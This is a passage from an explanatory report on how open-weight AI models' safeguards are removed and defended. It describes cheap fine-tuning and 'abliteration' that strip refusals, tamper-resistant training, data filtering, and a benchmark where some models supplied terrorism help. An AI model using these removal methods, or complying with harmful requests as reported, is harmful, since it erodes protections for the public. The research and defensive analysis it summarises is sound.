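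Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for that use, which probably excludes a general image model. It does not cover possessing a tool. But creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since 6 February, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* took effect. In October the Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

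Section 99 also gives suppliers a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. A filter on the supplier's own server might well help meet that standard, but a filter that every user can switch off seems unlikely to be enough by itself.

Other governments have moved more slowly against the tools themselves. The EU was still negotiating a law on AI-made images of child abuse in March, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). In October, Tech Times UK described an EU ban on nudification apps as still to come. American federal action has focused on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized websites that carried fake nudes of famous women, according to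 TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### One user, one victim

Four of the argument's five premises fit Stable Diffusion closely. People could run it without the filter, and many wanted to. Removing the filter did not reduce image quality, because the filter was separate from the model. Further training even made some versions better than the original at producing abusive images. Users faced no later obstacle either, since making an image requires no laboratory or special materials.

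The premise that a few users can do serious harm is only partly true here. One person can do lasting damage to a classmate or a former partner. But the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who do this, so if a filter on a popular website or the threat of prison deters half of them, it prevents about half the harm.

One modified model can serve hundreds of people, so stopping its maker early could prevent far more abuse than stopping a single user, provided that other people have not already copied the model. The British offences of making and supplying such models target makers and sellers, but the offences are too new for anyone to know how often the police will find the offenders.

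## Llama and its successors: refusals trained into the weights, and attempts to make them last

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2, a language model it published in July 2023, to refuse harmful requests. Unlike Stable Diffusion's filter, which was a separate program that people could leave out, these refusals could be removed only by changing the model's weights. By October two groups of researchers had done this cheaply, one of them with as few as ten examples. Other researchers have since tried to train refusals that survive such changes. They have made some refusals harder to remove, but have often made the model worse in the process.

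### Why refusal training is a thin layer

Meta trained Llama 2 in two stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the next piece of text across about two trillion words and parts of words, and it picked up nearly all its knowledge. In the second, Meta taught it to behave like an assistant, using about 27,500 sample answers and more than a million human judgements about which of two answers was better. This second stage was much smaller, and safety was only one of its aims.

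The second stage, refusal training, changes when the model uses its knowledge but does little to the knowledge itself. A model that won't tell a would-be murderer how a poison works still needs the same facts to answer a medical student, so the training teaches it to distinguish the two requests and decline the first.

An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning often just removes the refusals and adds no new ability. That helps explain why so few examples are enough. It also means that a model stripped of its refusals is no better at chemistry than before and still makes any mistakes it made about poisons.

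As a language model reads a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern in those numbers, called a direction, that accompanied refusals. When they suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, which is good evidence that the pattern causes refusals.

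Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, since later researchers found several that affect it in the same model. But the original discovery let people remove refusals by editing the weights, without further training. They call this method "abliteration" and have used it to make many of the stripped models now in circulation.

### What it cost to remove Llama 2's refusals

Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* in October 2023. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has seven billion weights, gave clearly harmful answers to 0.3% of their test requests. That figure rose to 50% after they fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples, and to 80% with 100 examples.

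They did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune for a fee. Training on ten examples cost under 20 cents and raised its rate from 1.8% to almost 89%. OpenAI could respond by screening its customers' training data or withdrawing the service, but Meta could do neither for Llama 2.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on ordinary instructions and answers with nothing harmful in them. The rate at which it complied with harmful requests still rose to about 16%. A company that adapts a model to its own business can therefore weaken the refusals without meaning to or noticing.

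In the same month, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Using one graphics chip and less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. The model still did about as well as before on two tests of general ability.

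A model that rarely refuses may still give bad answers. Llama 2 was weak by current standards, and a confident answer about a weapon can be wrong. The two papers are strong evidence that removing refusals was cheap, but weak evidence about how much harm the modified models could do.

Whether a model loses ability along with its refusals depends on how carefully someone removes them. When Kuo and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, its score on a broad general-knowledge exam fell only from 68% to 67%. A cruder attack can ruin a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Chinese model Qwen3-8B to be as compliant as possible regardless of side effects, and its score on a harder exam fell from 59% to 18%. But an attacker can start again from the original file as often as needed and keep the best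 result.

### Intact and stripped models in the counter-terrorism benchmark

Most safety tests use a model as its developer released it. In *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, published on 1 July 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism also tested two open-weight models whose refusals other people had removed. The benchmark covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded almost 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism.

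The test was easy for a model to pass. Each request was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt, and the questions covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. The testers worded requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research. They also ran ordinary web searches for the same information to grade how much an answer added to what a competent person would find anyway.

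The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. If every model answered the same number of questions, the 25 intact models fully refused a little over 60% of the time on average.

So stripping out the refusals made a large difference, but an attacker would not have needed to do it for many of these requests, because the intact models already answered them. Around a third of all answers gave an attacker useful help beyond a web search, and 15% opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Describing a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. Models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of guns.

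Closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The ranking covers the models as released, and anyone can try to remove Falcon3's refusals.

A second run in October covered more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), three in five failed, either by scoring below 90 out of 100 or by giving one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every model with its refusals removed failed. Because a model can fail this strict test with a single bad answer, that result is less informative than one model's scores before and after removal. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its refusals intact and about 3 without them.

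This is a very clean comparison because the two versions have the same knowledge. It also shows how misleading a test of the released version can be, since intact Llama 3.1 was one of the safer models by the benchmark's standard.

It is less clear how much terrorists have gained from stripped models. According to The Express Tribune, the researchers identified one extremist chatbot but no other case in which such groups had used the models they tested. The organisation also lists over 30 cases in which AI assisted in terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers AI tools of all kinds, so it does not measure what stripped models contributed, and a link to a death does not mean that AI caused it.

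Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to build refusal so deeply into open-weight models that nobody can remove it without destroying the models' useful abilities. His organization does not want to ban these models. Researchers have been trying to build similar safeguards since before the benchmark existed.

### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary refusal training improves a model's behaviour as it stands. Tamper-resistant training tries to improve how the model will behave after somebody has attacked it. The best-known method is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It repeats three steps many times:

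1. The program makes a copy of the model and runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on the copy.
2. It measures how willing the attacked copy is to give harmful answers.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have achieved less.

If the program did nothing else, it could succeed by wrecking the model, since a model that produces nonsense can't help an attacker. So it also penalises damage to ordinary answers. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

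H + λD

where H is the average harmfulness after the simulated attacks, D is the damage to ordinary ability, and λ is a number that sets how much the developer cares about D. A developer who chooses a small λ gets more resistance and a worse model.

Researchers hope to find weights that fine-tuning can only slowly push towards harmful behaviour, so that an attacker who once needed a few dozen steps needs thousands. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a handful of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues first reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, but changed this to hundreds in the later conference version.

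Another method, SEAM, is meant to arrange the weights so that training the model to be harmful also makes it worse at everything else. This would be a stronger deterrent if attackers had only one copy, but someone who ruins a copy can go back to the original and try a different attack.

Both methods require the developer to anticipate attacks, but the developer can simulate only some of them before publishing the weights. An attacker can then study the defence for as long as they like and choose an attack the developer did not prepare for.

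### What happened in the re-tests

Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues examined TAR and an older defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as presenting the training examples in a different random order, could be enough to break a defence that had appeared resistant. They argued that testing such defences is very hard, that published results had misled people about how durable the safeguards were, and that researchers should claim resistance only to the attacks they have examined thoroughly. They did not conclude that such defences are impossible.

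Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the field. People who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but in the best outside test Casper and colleagues know of, a defence resisted several hundred fine-tuning steps. Examples and steps are different units, so the comparison is rough. Still, one would expect outsiders to report lower resistance, because they have more reason than a defence's inventor to spend weeks looking for the settings that break it.

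Hossain and colleagues designed their benchmark, published in February 2026, partly to deal with this problem. They attacked 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in nine ways, ranging from harmless fine-tuning that erodes refusals by accident to training meant to remove them. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. Results counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam.

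A separate grading program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B with some added defence, including TAR. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement in the group. But before anyone attacked it, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, so few people would choose the TAR model over the original.

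They then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none of the 21 resulting models both withstood the full set of attacks and remained useful. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, yet attackers could still make these models give answers that scored at least 0.70 on average for harmfulness. The harmfulness score overstates the danger, because the grading program gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, and a model that fails nearly every exam question is probably giving answers that are convincing but wrong.

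The defences did better against a weak attack, which allowed at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score on one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score on a Llama model was still 0.41. This protection could be valuable to a business whose training data happens to contain a few bad examples. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 0.82 or higher for every version of the same defences.

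Most of the models in these tests are small. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning one 70-billion-weight Llama model and one 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 64 harmful examples produced scores of 0.93 and 0.86, slightly higher than for the eight-billion-weight versions. These experiments gave no sign that size makes refusals harder to remove, but the largest open-weight models of 2026 have more than a trillion weights, and changing one takes much more expensive hardware.

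### Attacks that skip the training

TAR and SEAM are both designed to defend a model against harmful fine-tuning. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested them against an attack that uses no fine-tuning, by editing the refusal direction out of versions of Llama 3.1 8B with each defence. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard test sets.

| Version of the model | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
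|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on the second set. These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as successful if any variant worked. But ten variants chosen in advance recovered 85% of the full effect on average, so an attacker would not need many attempts.

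TAR held up better, but the TAR model scored 47% on the general-knowledge exam, against 68% for the ordinary one. Its resistance also varied a lot between experiments. In a later test on the same Llama model and BeaverTails set, with a different set-up, the edit succeeded on 83% of requests instead of 26%.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that applies TAR's idea to the new attack. During training, their program edits the refusal direction out of the model and then adjusts the weights so that the edited version would be less harmful. On the Llama model, this reduced the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 43%, compared with 77% on the undefended model, and the edit's to 67%. These are real improvements, but the edit is still effective, working on about two requests in three. The new defence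 alone also made a smaller Google model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

They admit that no defence they tested closes the gap. They also think the problem is not specific to any one method, because a defence that suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them leaves that knowledge for the next attack to recover. The main alternative is to filter the training data.

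A newer result is more encouraging. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) reports that three Carnegie Mellon researchers, one of whom also worked on the May paper, announced a defence in September that edits a finished model's weights and takes little compute. It cut the success rate of one standard attack on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%, and that of an automated attack from 88.7% to 18%. Some defences therefore work against some attacks. But these figures cover only attacks that remove a refusal direction, and a developer also has to worry about fine-tuning. The defence may also prove weaker when other people test it, as TAR did.

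### Can enough training undo any safeguard?

Casper and colleagues claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. This is true because fine-tuning can change every weight in the file. In the extreme case, an attacker could discard the original values and retrain the whole model from scratch, and no safeguard stored in those values could stop him. But the claim is less discouraging than it sounds, because it would hold even for a defence that cost as much to remove as the model cost to build, and developers would welcome such a defence.

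Whether someone has "enough data" also depends on what they want the model to do. Examples of compliant answers are easy to find or write, so a lack of data hardly slows down someone who only wants to remove refusals. Material for teaching a model a dangerous subject that its training didn't cover may be much harder to find.

The experiments show that attacks costing very little can defeat the refusal defences researchers have built so far. They don't prove that a far better defence is impossible. Casper and colleagues suggest some approaches to try, such as training against a wider variety of attacks or starting during the first stage of training, but they also say there may be a fundamental limit to how deeply anyone can bury knowledge that a model has already learned.

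### Measuring the cost

Researchers usually report resistance as a number of steps, which is hard to interpret. Five thousand steps sounds like a lot, yet Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A more useful measure compares the cost of undoing the safeguard with the cost of the attacker's other route, which is to train an equivalent model that never had it:

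r = cost of undoing the safeguard ÷ cost of training an equivalent model afresh

If r is close to zero, the safeguard adds almost nothing to what someone who already has the weights must spend to get an unrestricted model. If r is 1, the attacker gains nothing by starting from the published model. A developer has no reason to push r above 1, because attackers would then build their own model.

Llama 2 makes a good example because figures exist for both costs. Meta reported that the largest model took about 1.72 million hours of computing on A100 chips. Suppose an hour on one chip costs $2. Training the model afresh would then cost about $3.44 million in computing. Lermen and colleagues removed its refusals for at most $200, so

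r = 200 ÷ 3,440,000 ≈ 0.00006

or about one part in 17,000. At $1 an hour it would be one part in 8,600, which makes no practical difference. Neither cost includes salaries, and the cost of training afresh also leaves out failed experiments and collecting the data, so the true ratio is probably lower still.

If a defence made removal 50 times as expensive, the attacker would pay $10,000 instead of $200, and r would rise to about 0.3%. To raise r to 10%, the defence would have to multiply the cost by about 1,700. None of the defences in these tests has come close to that against an attacker who can choose the method.

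The ratio also explains why better tamper resistance may do little good if only one developer adopts it. The attacker's alternative is the cheapest way to get a model of similar ability, which may not involve training one. If another company has published a comparable model with ordinary refusal training, the attacker can remove the refusals from that one for a few hundred dollars. Tamper resistance is therefore most useful while the model is clearly better than other open-weight models, and that lead may not last long.

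A small ratio can still be a large sum of money. If a model cost $100 million to train, an r of 1% would mean $1 million, which would keep out hobbyists and most criminals, but not a government. To know how many people could remove a model's safeguards, a developer needs that sum as well as the ratio.

Even refusals that are very hard to remove may protect less than they appear to, because only the first person has to do the work of removing them. According to 蕃新聞's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), at the end of August 2026 a startup launched a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come out earlier that month, with its refusals removed and, the company says, its abilities intact. The startup can spread the cost of removing the refusals over all its customers.

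## Leaving dangerous knowledge out: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The defences for Llama were designed to make refusals hard to remove, but they left the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Data filtering is meant to keep that knowledge out from the start. If this works, an attacker can't get the knowledge by removing refusals and has to teach the model the subject, which requires good teaching material.

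Filtering therefore targets the premise that an unrestricted version stays about as capable as the original. Researchers have tested filtering on biology, using small models they built for the purpose. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar for hacking on one of the world's most capable open-weight models.

### Filtering out biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents that touched on subjects related to biological weapons. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words).

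Their full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data.
2. A small AI classifier checks the rest and decides which of them really concern dangerous biology. A research paper on making a virus more infectious should fail, but a health leaflet that mentions pathogens should pass.

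The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did, so the extra computing is not a serious objection to filtering. A bigger problem is that the filter probably discarded a lot of harmless text, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of documents there.

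O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory techniques and similar subjects. The questions are a proxy, covering knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but is not itself dangerous. A model can easily score above chance without that knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

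The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the biology questions covered only school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues left out virology because it overlaps with what they had filtered, so we can't tell from their results how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist, the person most likely to need the discarded text.

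### How much retraining the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the proxy subjects. They report that the models resisted relearning it throughout. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defences they tested could withstand. One of those was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the proxy subjects.

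Ten thousand steps is still not much work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Counting only computing, undoing the filter might cost a small fraction of what it costs to train a new model, though that fraction must be more than 1/1,800 because this attack did not succeed.

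O'Brien and colleagues think the teaching material is the real obstacle. Making the proxy questions and accompanying documents, as part of a larger collection, cost over $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly dangerous material should be harder to get than the proxy. But they say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

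The models were modest, with no chat training, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered one got about half the proxy questions right. Casper nevertheless said in a University of Oxford press release about the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and found that the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker who has the right document could therefore ask the model to explain it. Many AI systems can also find the document themselves by searching the web.

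O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, since the person could have done the search themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may find a paper but not understand it.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to add. Instead, this training often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy test, perhaps because even false biology helped them recognise plausible-sounding answers.

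For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A company could train one filtered model for everybody and give only vetted researchers access to a database of the missing material.

### A proof that absence is not a guarantee

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the reasoning behind filtering in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They proved that a developer who has removed all information about a subject can't promise, on those grounds alone, that the model will be slow to learn it.

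They measure information as mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. If a developer leaves out documents that have no connection with the rest of the data, the mutual information between those documents and the weights is zero, because the weights would have been the same whatever the documents contained.

Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the model multiplies it by a, and the correct answer is x itself. Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0. It then outputs 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is

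½(a − 1)²

and one ordinary training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, where the error is zero. The model had no information about the answer, and it learned the task perfectly in one step.

This is possible because filtering removes particular documents but leaves most of the general knowledge that makes them easy to learn from. Similarly, a biology graduate who has never read a virology textbook will learn from one faster than a historian would.

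Rosati and colleagues also give a more general argument. It is often possible to change a model's weights without changing any of its answers. The resulting versions contain the same information, but they can learn at different speeds during fine-tuning. If an attacker can easily switch between versions, a guarantee has to hold for the version that learns fastest.

The proof rules out one kind of guarantee. It does not imply that real filtered models relearn quickly, since the example with one weight is about as easy to teach as a model can be.

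### The re-test

Rosati and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* for 293 steps on questions from the proxy test, and held out 100 others to test what the models had learned. They used both models as released, an equivalent version of the filtered model that learns faster, and an equivalent version of the unfiltered model that learns more slowly. The table shows the average share of correct answers over three runs.

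| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower version | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster version | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The faster filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions used in training, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. But a model can memorise questions it has trained on, so new questions are a better test of knowledge. On the new questions, the faster model closed 8.7 points of the original 14.7-point gap, or about 60%. The remaining gap is six questions out of 100, which could easily be chance.

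The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model, while the logic of the proof requires comparing both models in their fastest versions. If they had sped up the unfiltered model too, it might have learned faster and widened the gap again.

Rosati and colleagues also used a different attack. They fine-tuned on fewer than 1,200 quiz questions, which can't contain much virology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used millions of words of scientific text. Some of the improvement on new questions probably came from learning how such quizzes work. Rosati and colleagues used the whole question set, including questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because models could guess the answers. After fine-tuning, the filtered model as released scored 45.3% on the new questions, about what one would expect from always picking the longest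 answer.

Still, the re-test seriously weakens the claim that the filtered model had "no basis" for learning dangerous material. It also makes the figure of 10,000 steps less impressive, because that came from attacks on the models as released. The result that most undercuts the earlier study is that the slower unfiltered model took longer than the released filtered model to reach 60% on the training questions, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. A developer who reports only how many steps a model withstood therefore hasn't shown that it resisted because knowledge was missing.

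In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the earlier resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. Three short runs on quiz questions are too little evidence for that claim. Later in the paper, they limit it to the runs and step counts they tried, and say their result is about guarantees, not about whether filtering is useful.

The filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one when they were released, and switching to a faster version does not give an attacker the material to teach them more. If getting that material is the main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues believe, most of the case for filtering in biology still holds. However, developers no longer have an easy way to prove how well filtering works.

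### What Moonshot cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and said it would publish the full weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive abilities amid growing fears of AI-assisted hacking. Moonshot did this by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

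It measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the cuts, Moonshot's further training since Kimi K3 would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that gain. The released model still scores more than twice as high on this test as Kimi K3, the model it replaced.

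Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model safe. Its own figures suggest that it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, below the uncut version of K3.1 Pro but above the released one. By the standard of marginal risk, the cuts mattered more than a drop of 9.5 points suggests. But they can't have mattered much to an attacker willing to download DeepSeek's model instead.

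All these numbers come from Moonshot. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report, though an unusually frank one about hacking. Outsiders can test the released model through Moonshot's service. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, links to results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on defensive cybersecurity, a different skill from breaking in. An independent test of the model's offensive ability, like the one UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran on the earlier Kimi K3, would be better evidence. But even that could not confirm the effect of the cuts, because outsiders would also need the version trained without them for comparison.

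K3.1 Pro is also not a larger trial of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more of the training that follows the main training run. Leaving hacking material out of that later training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The model probably missed out on practice more than knowledge, and practice may be easier to restore. Judging how well the cuts would last would require fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks and then measuring its score.

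### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for data filtering, because offensive and defensive skills are closely connected. Someone repairing a flaw in a program has to recognise it and understand what an attacker could do with it. Security staff often confirm that a flaw is serious by showing they can exploit it. A filter strict enough to remove everything an attacker could use would also remove much of what defenders need.

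Hacking uses many general skills. A model that is good at reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and trying again after a failure will be fairly good at finding flaws, even if it has seen few examples of attacks. Moonshot's results fit this. K3.1 Pro received far more training than Kimi K3 in coding and other work, and its hacking score rose by almost 48 points even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material. Some relevant material may have remained, but much of the rise probably came from general improvement.

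Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, such as which change to a virus had which effect. Researchers found those facts through experiments, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works here because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents.

The cost of teaching the model afterwards also differs between biology and hacking. A computer can check within seconds whether an attempt to exploit a program worked, so someone with enough computing power can produce new practice material automatically. Checking a claim about a virus requires a laboratory. The need for an expensive dataset protects a filtered biology model, but it may not be much of an obstacle in hacking.

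Filtering can fail in biology and chemistry as well. Casper and colleagues report that it has not produced lasting safeguards for narrower scientific topics, and cite a finding that one attempt failed on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They also don't know whether larger models, which often need fewer examples to learn something, require stricter filters. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model of that size might also infer some missing facts from harmless documents that mention them indirectly.

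### The next developer's data

Even a perfect filter affects only the model whose developer used it. The largest language models learn partly from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that anyone can download, as *Is there a safe version of the common crawl* points out. If one company removes the virology from its copy, another company can still train on the original. In 2025, O'Brien reported in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* seeing little about data filtering from the developers of open models.

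A second developer may leave its training data unfiltered without wishing to help attackers. Filtering takes effort, discards some useful text and could put off biologists or security firms, so a company that sees no benefit to itself may not do it. Filtering also has to happen before the training it is meant to affect, so a developer who decides on it late has to repeat expensive work. Even if developers do filter, unfiltered models that people have already downloaded remain available.

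O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. They judged the unfiltered model safe to release because it was weaker than existing open-weight models of the same size, which had no such filter either. They did not publish the documents they had removed.

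## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the version without safeguards before release

Tamper-resistant training and data filtering are attempts to make a safeguard last. A developer can instead assume that it won't last and privately build the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could make. The developer then tests that version and publishes the original model's weights only if the result is tolerable.

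OpenAI tested a version without safeguards in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, who ran the tests as OpenAI employees, describe them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They point out that other developers had recently judged the danger of their open-weight models by how often the released version refused unsafe requests, though an attacker would not use that version.

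### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues tested the larger of the two models. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than a hobbyist who spends $200 removing the refusals from Llama 2.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. OpenAI then tried to make it better at biology and hacking with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In biology, it practised answering specialist questions, finding mistakes in laboratory instructions and searching the web as it worked. In hacking, it practised on 264 competition puzzles that involve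 breaking into deliberately flawed programs. OpenAI did not publish the resulting weights.

OpenAI compared this version with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. For biology, OpenAI also compared this version with three leading open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

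### What the worst version could do

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts on those questions, but it was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, mostly by small margins. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead, because the other models did not get the same extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open-weight models in biology, but would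 not substantially advance the frontier.

The hacking training barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

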